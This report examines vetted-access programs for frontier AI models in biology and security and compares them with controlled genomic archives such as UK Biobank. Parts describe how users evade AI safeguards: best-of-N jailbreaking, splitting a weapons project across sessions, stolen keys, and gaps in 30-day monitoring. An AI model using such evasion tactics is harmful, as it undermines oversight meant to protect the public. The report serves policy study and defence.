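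By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Opening it adds an entry to a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

As of 17 November, Anthropic let eligible security customers who already had zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2, but mentioned no such exception for life scientists. The exception covered only an organisation's internal work. For other work, the security program required data storage and the possibility of human review. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, did not yet support that review, so most of its customers could not join the program.

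OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Biology Research do not set a storage period or mention zero data retention, so both presumably depend on the customer's main contract. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Rosalind does not mention storage or suspension either. In April, the company warned that it might restrict the use of its security models under zero data retention. A biologist with confidential data would have to ask OpenAI about its retention rules before signing.

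### What a record shows that one request does not

Offline monitoring means analysing stored usage. By May 2025, Anthropic was using more powerful classifiers for this than for blocking requests as they arrived. Offline classifiers can take longer and read more because they do not have to decide quickly during a live conversation.

A longer record reveals several kinds of misuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. Each might look like an ordinary question, but together they are plainly an attack. Stored usage data can also show a change in how an account is used, which may mean that someone has stolen its credentials. In one case from the September report, criminals used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

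Attackers also split a project into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group spread its work over many sessions so that none revealed the full aim, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to prepare price enquiries, tender documents and supplier lists, apparently to obtain goods for Russian defence customers. Anthropic says each request looked mundane.

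Offline monitoring still misses a good deal. If a user asks eight revealing questions three weeks apart, a 30-day record never holds more than two of them. Anthropic could still connect the questions if its systems flagged the early ones, because it keeps flagged data for longer. A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. One researcher in China, who was building software to suppress air defences, used Claude alongside a second model that ran on an internal network. A user whose questions all fit an approved vaccine project could pass the answers to someone else.

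There is no public evidence yet of how well monitoring works on vetted scientists. In its September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation. But few outsiders had Mythos then, and the first life scientists were only just enrolling. The other misuse cases in the report involved weaker models, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the accounts had looser safeguards.

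### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many of Anthropic's business customers understood why it wanted to keep prompts but found the rule hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it will work:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own account with a cloud provider, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
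2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities, and for stolen credentials.
3. If the systems find something, they alert the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

Customers can choose the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

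Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to find people to investigate the alerts. A large bank already has a team for this. A university would need someone who can tell a normal virology question from a worrying one, and that person may well be a colleague of the scientist under review. At a small biotech company, the reviewer might work for the scientist.

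Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if the customer ignores an alert, whether the customer must report confirmed misuse, or when Anthropic would cut off access. If Anthropic relies on the customer to act, the system protects well against a rogue employee or a stolen password but poorly against an institution that is itself misusing the model. The September report includes a Chinese user whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, and alerts sent to such an employer would achieve nothing. OpenAI's biology terms are stricter because they require the customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic could add the same duty without taking back custody of the data.

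More than 100 customers helped design the system, including several of the largest US banks, but Anthropic's announcement names no university among them. On 2 December, Anthropic still described general availability as upcoming. Customers can request access through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* form, but approval isn't guaranteed. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

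### Warning, suspension and renewal

A security customer may get no warning before it loses access. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it does not promise on its help page to notify the institution's administrator. An administrator can expect to hear first only under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where alerts go to the customer.

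Narrowing a team's access lets Anthropic restore some blocks without ending the team's work, which is useful when only one part of a project worries the reviewers.

OpenAI's power over its biology customers is broader. Without having to find misuse first, it can take whatever action it thinks necessary to protect its services or business, including adding conditions or ending access without a refund. It can also change the terms by posting a new version, which a laboratory accepts by continuing to use the program.

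Scientists have few formal ways to object. A security customer who thinks a safeguard has blocked legitimate work can fill in a form, and Anthropic's staff will review the block. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic doesn't say whether users it has removed can reapply or have their cases reviewed.

If the press report is right, Anthropic's life sciences grants come up for renewal every year, or every six months for high-risk projects. Neither Anthropic's security help page nor OpenAI's biology terms set an end date. OpenAI can request new documents at any time, but it has to remember to ask. A fixed renewal date makes scientists describe their project again, so an honest laboratory that has gradually changed direction would have to report the change.

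### An antibody project that drifts

Suppose a university laboratory gets access to the fuller version of a model for designing antibodies against a respiratory virus. Over six months, one researcher's requests move away from that purpose.

| Month | The researcher asks | Within the declared purpose? | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For antibodies that bind to a protein on the virus's surface | Yes | Nobody needs to |
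| 3 | Which changes to that protein would stop the antibodies from binding | Yes, because a useful drug has to cope with such changes | An offline monitor, because the answer also describes how the virus could escape immunity |
| 5 | Whether the changed viruses could still infect human cells | Arguably | An offline monitor, a human reviewer or a colleague |
| 6 | How to make one of them spread more easily | No | A safety classifier, an offline monitor or the university's biosafety committee |

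A sensible reviewer would not revoke the researcher's access in month 3, since antibody developers need to know which changes defeat their drug. Month 5 is the best time to act, because nobody has yet done anything that needs undoing. The AI developer could ask what the question is for, and the laboratory could explain its purpose or amend its application.

In month 6 a safety classifier may block the request, because the fuller versions keep some safeguards. If it does, the researcher gets no answer and the developer has a clear reason to investigate. If the classifier misses the request, an offline monitor may find it hours or days later, after the researcher has read the answer. Suspending the account prevents further answers, but the researcher still has that one. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude by the time Anthropic banned its accounts.

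At that stage the university can do more than the developer, because it can stop the experiment, secure the samples and read the laboratory notebooks. To do so, it has to know about the problem. Under Anthropic's default rules, it might find out only if Anthropic chose to tell it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it would receive the alert. Under OpenAI's terms, the person the university named to oversee access should already be watching for such a change.

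The 30-day limit also affects the investigation, because by month 6 Anthropic would have deleted the conversations from months 1 and 3 unless its systems had flagged them. A reviewer would see a question about making a virus spread, and perhaps the one before it, but not the steps that led there from a legitimate drug project. Without those steps, an innocent researcher could look worse, or a deliberate plan could look like a single bad question. According to The Stack, customers set their own storage periods with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so a university could keep the record for the whole project.

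### Unpublished results, patents and patients

Scientists who use these models for real work have to put unpublished results into their prompts. Anthropic says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. Eligible organisations can also ask for logs of who has accessed their stored data. These measures protect fairly well against training on the data and casual reading of it, but a scientist who pays for a personal account is covered by different terms and has to check those.

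Rules on logging, audit and revocation don't remove the suspicion that comes from Anthropic running its own laboratory. In September the company announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. A Copenhagen biologist said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The New York Times reported that the group also said it had shared its findings with Claude. That does not show that Anthropic's scientists saw the group's conversations, and two teams can easily study the same enzymes independently. But the dispute shows why access logs matter, since an independent auditor who could inspect them might be able to settle whether anyone had opened the data.

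An inventor can also lose the right to patent something that has already become public. A prompt stored under a confidentiality agreement should not normally count as publication, but a leak before the inventor files could jeopardise the patent. A cautious company may therefore describe its project vaguely on its access application and use code names in its prompts. Both habits make monitoring less effective and resemble attempts to evade it. Companies would have less reason for such caution if the developer let them update a vague description after filing for the patent.

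Patient data is harder to accommodate. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, hospitals and other regulated organisations could not adopt Anthropic's new models because storing data would break privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. This overstates the law, which allows hospitals to use outside companies to process patient data under suitable contracts. Still, a hospital may have promised patients or an ethics committee something stricter. It could use Mythos for virology in one workspace and a weaker model with zero data retention for patient records in another. That works unless the research needs Mythos and patient records together, as a study of how patients' immune systems respond to a virus might.

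Anthropic warns that zero data retention may not cover what outside websites receive when Claude searches the web. A search for an unpublished drug target could therefore reveal it to another company.

Some scientists will worry more about being accused than about secrecy. Anthropic shares information about suspected misuse with authorities when it thinks that is appropriate, but it doesn't know whether the researchers it blocked this year were trying to make a weapon, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes. Most alerts will probably concern innocent people, just as most blocked requests do. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert goes to the scientist's employer instead of a stranger. A good employer will understand the work and clear the alert quickly, but a junior researcher might still avoid asking legitimate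 questions about dangerous viruses.

For a laboratory that studies viruses and holds no patient data, 30 days of storage is probably a smaller problem than a public model that blocks most of its work. A hospital, or a company with a valuable unfiled patent, has better reason to wait for customer-controlled storage. Neither arrangement does much to reduce the fear of a mistaken accusation, which depends on how fairly people handle the alerts.

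### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its transparency report (Anthropic, 2026). That figure covers all users and all kinds of violation, and predates the life sciences program. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published how many vetted users it has warned, restricted or removed, how many alerts were mistaken, or the results of any audit of its reviewers. A scientist deciding whether to sign therefore cannot estimate the chance of a wrongful suspension.

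No outside body is known to check the companies' decisions about vetted scientists, and neither company has published an appeals procedure for those who lose access. Anthropic's account of the misuse it has stopped also lacks a known outside check, and The National (2026) quotes a critic on X who complained that nobody could verify the company's claims. Describing exactly how it caught someone would help the next attacker, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold those details, but that reason doesn't apply to yearly totals of alerts, confirmed cases, suspensions and reversals. In a program with only a few dozen participants, these totals might identify a laboratory, so a developer could first give them to an independent reviewer and publish them once the program had grown.

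## What do controlled-access genomic and health data show?

Medical archives have vetted scientists for much longer than AI companies have, and some of their failures are public. UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and has shared it with approved researchers since 2012. In April 2026 it learned that people were offering some of this data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. Its inquiry shows how vetting can fail after an organisation has approved the right people, although archives and AI models differ enough to limit the comparison.

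### Who gets the data, and who decides

The Human Genome Project put its human DNA sequences on the web for anyone to use immediately, and researchers wrote this practice into the Bermuda Principles of 1996, according to *Data sharing policy design for consortia*. Later studies linked people's DNA to their illnesses, which made open release riskier. Removing names doesn't eliminate the risk, because someone can combine the data with other public records. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* describes a study that used genealogical databases to link a surname to a person's genomic data. Archives therefore publish summaries for everyone and keep individual records for approved researchers.

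In the United States, many of these records are in dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A senior researcher uses an NIH account to request specific datasets and describe the project. An official authorized to act for the researcher's institution must also sign. A data access committee then decides, mainly by checking whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. If cancer patients consented only to cancer research, the committee should refuse a diabetes project, however good it is. Approved users must not try to identify anyone and must report incidents such as an accidental release of data, according to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*. Approval lasts a year, and the researcher has to report progress to renew it.

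The European Genome-phenome Archive, run from Britain and Spain, stores data, but the institution that deposited a dataset names the committee that decides who may use it. A scientist who wants data from three hospitals may therefore have to persuade three committees and sign three agreements, much as a biologist who wants the fuller versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models has to satisfy each company separately.

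UK Biobank itself decides who gets access to any of its collection. An institution must have a record of legitimate health research and be in a country that is not under British, American or European Union sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and affiliation, and the research must concern health and serve the public interest. The institution then signs a non-negotiable contract.

| | dbGaP | European Genome-phenome Archive | UK Biobank |
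|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An NIH data access committee | The depositing institution's committee | UK Biobank's staff and Access Committee |
| Main check | Whether the project fits the participants' consent | Varies by dataset | Whether the applicants are genuine, and whether the research concerns health and serves the public |
| Who signs | The researcher and the institution | Varies by dataset | The institution |
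| How long access lasts | One year, renewable | Varies by dataset | Up to three years, with yearly reports |

Each institution confirms in a yearly report to UK Biobank that everyone with access is registered and that it is complying with the contract. UK Biobank suspends institutions that fail to report. It also compares researchers' publications with the project it approved and checks the authors' names against its list of registered users.

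### NIH's stricter rules

On 25 January 2025 NIH began requiring users of human genomic data from 20 of its repositories to meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard. An institution has to attest that its systems comply even if NIH doesn't fund the research, according to *ATTENTION*, a University of Michigan notice to researchers. Revision 2 of the standard contains 110 requirements. Lee (2025) told researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln that institutions had to examine their computer systems, find the gaps and write a plan to close them. A small college with one geneticist has to do much of that work for a single laboratory, while a large university can spread it over many projects.

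The rule also affects scientists who use AI. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore, scientists who analyse the data on another company's system must attest that the system complies with the rule. A geneticist who wanted to put dbGaP records into Mythos would presumably have to attest that Anthropic's servers comply, even if Anthropic's own program allowed the use.

NIH also requires developers who build and run tools for its data to report violations or unauthorised releases within 24 hours of learning of them and to follow up within three business days, according to COGR (2024), an association of American research institutions. OpenAI's biology terms set the same 24-hour limit for reporting suspected misuse.

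NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced tighter security for controlled data on 2 April. Two days later, NIH barred institutions in China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled repositories. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reported, citing an NIH spokesperson, that the agency was also ending projects already under way in those countries. The ban depends on where a researcher works, so a Chinese citizen at an American university could keep access. The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, by contrast, also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

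NIH has also restricted the use of its controlled data for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh. The risk described in UK Biobank's inquiry is that someone may be able to prompt a model trained on individual records into reproducing them. A person who received the model could then access data that no committee had approved them to see.

NIH may soon extend its access rules to more kinds of data. In December 2025 it proposed a single policy for controlled-access data and a revised genomic policy (Federal Register, 2025). The single policy would cover personal health data, individual records from clinical trials and facial images, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance. Repositories would have to confirm each applicant's identity and review each request before approving it.

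### UK Biobank's downloaded copies

From 2012 to mid-2024, UK Biobank let approved researchers download its data to their own computers, and more than 4,000 projects did so. UK Biobank first removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers, and institutions promised to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended.

Journals often ask scientists to publish the code behind an analysis, and some scientists accidentally published UK Biobank participants' data along with it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In March 2026 The Guardian reported finding a file with the hospital diagnoses and dates, sex, and month and year of birth of more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's permission, its journalists used the volunteer's month and year of birth and a major operation to find their entry, according to GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe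 dane zdrowotne*.

UK Biobank's chief executive replied that in 14 years there had been no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" (Collins (2026), in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*). This is somewhat reassuring, but someone who had identified a volunteer would have little reason to tell UK Biobank.

UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal takedown requests between July and December 2025, but some of the files stayed online for a long time in archives and other copies. It then gave researchers until 30 April 2026 to search their old code for data. From that date, they also had to run new code through an audit tool before posting it, according to UK Biobank's *Use of third-party code-sharing repositories*. Penalties include a permanent ban.

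UK Biobank had already begun to stop downloads of its data. Since 2024, with a few exceptions, it has required researchers on new projects to analyse the data on its Research Analysis Platform, which it opened to all researchers in 2021. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but had to let scientists download their results. Software did not check whether a results file contained participants' records, so someone could alter a table of records, save it as a new file and download it.

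UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a British framework for deciding whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs of research are safe. It checked outputs by reviewing researchers' publications, which would not catch someone who never meant to publish. A month before the sale listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) about the apparent lack of output checks. UK Biobank knew about the gap too. It had agreed in 2025 not to offer family doctors' records on the platform until it could check outputs, and it was buying an automated system to do so.

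### Three listings on a shopping site

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings that mentioned it, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these advertised records on all 500,000 participants.

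UK Biobank traced the samples by matching the coded identifiers in them to the projects that had received them. The inquiry that UK Biobank (2026) published in June describes the three cases:

- At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login to export the data.
- At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee, also unregistered, got in through a registered researcher's account.
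- A screenshot in the remaining listing showed identifiers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller had gone to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank had no clear explanation for this.

Ian Murray, the British technology minister, called the incident "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organization", according to TechRadar's *Health data from UK Biobank spotted for sale in China*. The hospitals were accredited, but the hospitals say at least two of the people who took the data were not. UK Biobank warns that it cannot independently verify this, and a hospital may find it easier to blame a student or a temporary worker than the scientist whose project it vouched for.

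Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. But a UK Biobank contractor obtained an extract from one seller, so a real buyer could probably have done the same.

UK Biobank banned four hospitals and moved to end all projects at two of them, including projects unrelated to the listings. Penalizing a whole institution gives it a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it also punishes scientists who did nothing wrong.

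### Six months without access

At the government's request, UK Biobank suspended its platform for everyone on 23 April. It stopped running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers, telling them to expect the platform back in early May. Its chief executive later announced phased access from September (Collins, in *UKB-RAP*). According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), he wrote on 22 October that an outside security firm had confirmed the platform was secure, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the staged reopening.

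Misconduct traced to a few hospitals stopped other people's work for at least six months. Researchers told UK Biobank that they had missed, or might miss, thesis deadlines, conference submissions and project milestones. Anthropic's shutdown in June also affected users who had done nothing wrong, but it lasted less than three weeks for Fable.

Staff will check files before researchers can take them off the reopened platform, and users will need two-factor login, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. The file check directly addresses the weakness the sellers used. Two-factor login helps against a stolen password, but a scientist who lends an account to a colleague can also approve the second login step.

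By 22 May, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals after the listings among the roughly 425,000 participants it could contact, or about one in 2,700. The rest evidently still thought the research was worth the risk, or were not worried enough to leave. The Health Research Authority, which oversees ethical review in Britain, said in *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* that it was investigating whether there had been a serious breach of the study's ethics approval.

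### Where the comparison with AI works

The archives' experience supports the AI companies' decision to deal with institutions. When Tongji Hospital investigated its temporary employee, it inspected their storage devices and reviewed all the data held locally, which UK Biobank could not have done from England. An AI company that discovers misuse in a laboratory will depend on the university in the same way. But the hospitals had signed contracts and submitted to yearly reporting, and staff still shared accounts. Contracts give the archive someone to hold responsible but do much less to prevent misuse.

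Requiring applicants to state a purpose also works for both health data and AI models. UK Biobank can compare a paper with the approved project, but the paper may appear years after the researcher received the data. An AI company can compare each prompt with the stated purpose while the work is going on, so it should notice a change of direction much earlier if it checks and the applicant described the project precisely.

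Renewing access agreements is useful even when a laboratory's work hasn't changed. NIH applied its new security standard to existing users when their agreements came up for renewal, so it didn't have to renegotiate every agreement at once. Because UK Biobank's contracts last three years, the last ordinary projects with downloaded data should end by April 2027. OpenAI's biology terms have no end date, and a laboratory accepts changes to them by continuing to work, so it may not notice what it has promised. A yearly renewal would require someone to read and sign the current terms.

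The same argument over country limits arises in both fields. One in five of UK Biobank's successful applications came from China, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. A ban like NIH's would have kept out the hospitals linked to the Xianyu listings, along with every honest Chinese applicant. It would not have stopped researchers elsewhere from accidentally uploading data to GitHub. It might also have prevented the warning UK Biobank received, since the anonymous researcher who reported the listings was presumably in China.

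### Where it breaks down

A leak of medical data puts participants at risk, but they agreed to take part and can withdraw. If an AI model helps a vetted user with a pathogen, the risk falls on members of the public, who never consented and can't opt out. A data access committee can check consent forms to see which uses participants allowed, while the reviewer of an application for Mythos has no such document and must decide how much danger to accept on the public's behalf.

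UK Biobank knows of three real sale listings among several thousand projects, and has no evidence that they led to anyone's identification. That may be an acceptable record for an archive whose data has contributed to more than 18,000 papers. The same failure rate would be much harder to accept if each failure could help a capable attacker make a weapon. AI companies can't treat the archives' long experience as proof that vetting is safe enough for the most dangerous biology. It is better evidence that vetting can work for less dangerous dual-use research, where one wrongly approved user is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

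A dataset also has fixed contents. A committee knows which records a diabetes researcher will receive, and the researcher can't get a different kind by rewording a question. A model will respond to whatever the user types, so approving a person for vaccine work doesn't limit the model to vaccines. The developer has to limit it by other means, such as classifiers that remain in place after approval. Archives vary in how closely they tie data to a purpose. UK Biobank at first released specific data for a specific question, but in 2016–2017 it began allowing exploratory projects with much broader data, so a project's stated purpose limited its researchers less.

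Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed Biosecurity Data Levels fall between the two cases, because they would control fixed datasets to limit how much AI models could help an attacker.

A developer that hosts its AI model can cut off access more completely than UK Biobank can. UK Biobank could close its platform in a day, but around 1,200 projects still held downloaded data under older contracts. The developer can suspend one account and leave the user with only saved answers, although one answer may be all an attacker needs. But developers lack UK Biobank's way of tracing a leak. Its coded identifiers show which project received a stolen table, while instructions from a model may carry no mark of the account that requested them. If the text appeared on a forum, the developer would have to search its logs, and Anthropic deletes those after 30 days by default unless it has flagged them.

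Access to a capable AI model can also change the risk of giving someone access to health data. UK Biobank's inquiry recommended new research into the risk that someone could identify participants, and named Claude and Mythos among the AI models the research should consider. A model good at connecting scattered facts might match a rare illness in a medical record to a post on social media. An AI company that gives vetted scientists a more capable model should therefore ask what data they will use with it, as well as what biology they will study.

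### Lessons for AI developers

Delay is the drawback that scientists are most likely to notice. A laboratory that waits three months for a committee's decision on US genomic data loses a quarter of a one-year grant period. Developers could shorten the wait by separating checks on things that change slowly, such as a university's insider controls, from checks on each project. Insider controls need only one review a year, so a second team at the same university should have to supply only its members' names and its research plan.

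Human checks at the end of the process also take many staff. UK Biobank estimated that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 360 researchers it emailed in April. In the second quarter of 2027, it expects to have an automated system that uses AI to decide which files need a person's attention. An AI company can't have a person read every answer to a vetted biologist either, since a single agent may produce thousands of lines in an afternoon. It will also have to let software make most of the decisions and leave the doubtful ones to human reviewers.

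The burden on small institutions comes mostly from fixed costs, such as meeting NIH's security standard or OpenAI's conditions on insider controls. A small college or a hospital in a poorer country can't reduce those costs by requesting less data or using the model less. An archive or a developer can reduce them by providing the secure environment, as UK Biobank does with its platform. Researchers then need much less security of their own, because the sensitive material is not supposed to leave. An AI company could similarly offer a managed workspace with logging and device checks already set up, which would suit universities better than a list of controls they have to build.

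Self-reporting has the worst record. About 700 institutions with expired UK Biobank contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted their data, although their contracts required it and UK Biobank had sent reminders. Some probably deleted it and forgot to say so, but UK Biobank can't tell which. Its inquiry recommended audits, which the contract already allowed. The hospitals in the Xianyu cases were also supposed to confirm every year that only registered people had access. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the case that institutions should keep overseeing how data are used after they grant access, instead of relying mainly on trust and an initial review.

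AI companies already watch use more closely than UK Biobank did, because every request passes through their servers. But institutions still vouch for many of their own controls, and a developer could cheaply test some of these claims. It could tie each account to one registered device, which would make logins harder to lend, and look for signs that two people are using the same account. It could also audit a random sample of institutions each year, so that an institution that made a false statement would risk being caught even if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

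Monitoring software might still miss misuse that a colleague notices. UK Biobank's tools for finding its data online did not flag the Xianyu listings. It learned of the listings from a researcher who asked to remain anonymous, and eleven days later another anonymous message alleged that a Chinese training company was misusing its data. A reporting channel like the one OpenAI requires of biology customers would not have helped if it led only to the researcher's own employer, so developers should also accept reports directly.

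Someone then has to act on the report. UK Biobank opened an incident within an hour of the email, but its full board didn't hear about it for a week, and the platform stayed open for nine days. Its inquiry recommended telling the board's standing committee within 24 hours. An AI company could suspend a suspect account within minutes, but only if the person who reads the report has the authority to do it.

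## How many people use these programs, and what has come of them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published few enrolment figures, and these count different things. Some count people the company planned to admit, some count organisations it had invited, and a few count users who had access. Nearly all the figures on results also come from the two companies, with much more detail on security than on biology.

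### Planned, invited and enrolled

On 14 April 2026 OpenAI said it was scaling up its security program to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams", which Axios reported as a plan to expand. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) presented the first organisations taking part, from open-source security teams to large enterprises. By November, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI was saying that "thousands" of security professionals took part in the program, now called Daybreak. That suggests it has met its target for individuals, but "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and it doesn't show how many of them are in the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

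Anthropic's first security program, Project Glasswing, was much smaller. Anthropic said roughly 50 partners had access in early April. On 2 June it extended the program to about 150 more organisations, but each had to meet its security requirements before getting the model, so at most about 200 members had access that month, and probably fewer. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. If the number were only 200,000, Glasswing would have reached at most about one in a thousand. Anthropic has since opened applications to individuals, but it is not known to have published a new total.

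There is no total for biologists. Anthropic said in August that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, but not how many. In November it still referred only to "a set of vetted organizations" across its security and biology programs. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI has named some GPT-Rosalind customers, adding the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk in June, and that it had by then opened the research preview to eligible organisations worldwide. Some foreign organisations could therefore use the model before OpenAI ended the preview in September.

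Anthropic's largest figure for scientists is the 10,000 Claude seats it offered in August, with no safeguards loosened. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reports that the company's AI for Science program has supported hundreds of projects with free credits, in fields from medicine to mathematics, and works with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. These figures indicate how many scientists Anthropic wants to reach, not how many it has vetted for Mythos.

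| Program | Date | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | April 2026 | Thousands of individuals, hundreds of teams | Planned |
| OpenAI, security | November 2026 | Thousands of professionals | Taking part, all tiers together |
| Anthropic, Glasswing | April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Had access |
| Anthropic, Glasswing | June 2026 | About 150 more organisations | Invited, with access to follow security checks |
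| Anthropic, life sciences | August 2026 | "First participants" | Enrolled, number not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | June 2026 | A few named customers | Had access, total not given |
| Anthropic, Claude team plan for scientists | August 2026 | 10,000 seats | Offered, with no safeguard loosened |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | October 2026 | Hundreds of projects | Supported, mainly with credits for standard models |

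### Software flaws found and fixed

Glasswing's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Within about a month, most had each found hundreds that they or the model rated high or critical, and together they had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox figures come closest to a before-and-after comparison, but Mozilla used the two models on different versions of the browser and may have searched harder the second time.

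Nobody outside the partnership can check the total of 10,000 flaws, because companies normally keep a flaw secret until users have had time to install the repair. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it and found the small number of patches suspicious. He also denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Anthropic cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. That supports the claim that Mythos is better at attacking, but it doesn't settle whether it finds more bugs.

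Anthropic's own scan of open-source software is easier to examine because the company publishes running totals. Coopersmith's post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), copied the first totals to a security mailing list in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the totals on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
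| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Software projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Most of the flaws seem to be real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 by November and confirmed 94.2% of them. Mythos Preview was less accurate about severity. Of the flaws it had rated high or critical that people had checked by May, 62.4% deserved that rating. If the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws relies on the model's own ratings, the true number may be closer to 6,000. Nearly two-thirds of the reports sent by November went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so those may include more false alarms.

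In May Anthropic attributed the low number of patches to several causes, including that many reports were recent, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and others were overloaded. The first explanation was weaker by November, more than five months after Anthropic sent the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 known patches repaired flaws from that batch, maintainers had fixed only 39% of it, unless many patches went uncounted.

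The backlog has also grown. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear the existing list at the pace it had been reporting flaws. Anthropic sent about 27 reports a day in the two months he measured, and about 21 a day from late May to early November. In that second period, Claude found over four new possible flaws for each one that Anthropic reported.

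Garrity also noticed that maintainers had fixed some flaws before Anthropic reported them, so other people may have found the same bugs independently. A count of the flaws Claude found therefore overstates how many would have stayed hidden without it.

These totals are weak evidence of what vetted outsiders achieve with the fuller version, because they cover every Claude model, including public ones, and Anthropic did the scanning itself. Two products that need no special vetting have produced more known fixes. Claude Enterprise customers repaired over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, which then ran on Opus 4.7, a public model. OpenAI said its scanner, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for over 3,000 serious vulnerabilities by April. The difference probably reflects who does the repairs more than which model finds the flaws, since companies can repair their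 own code immediately, while a volunteer who maintains a free library has to find the time.

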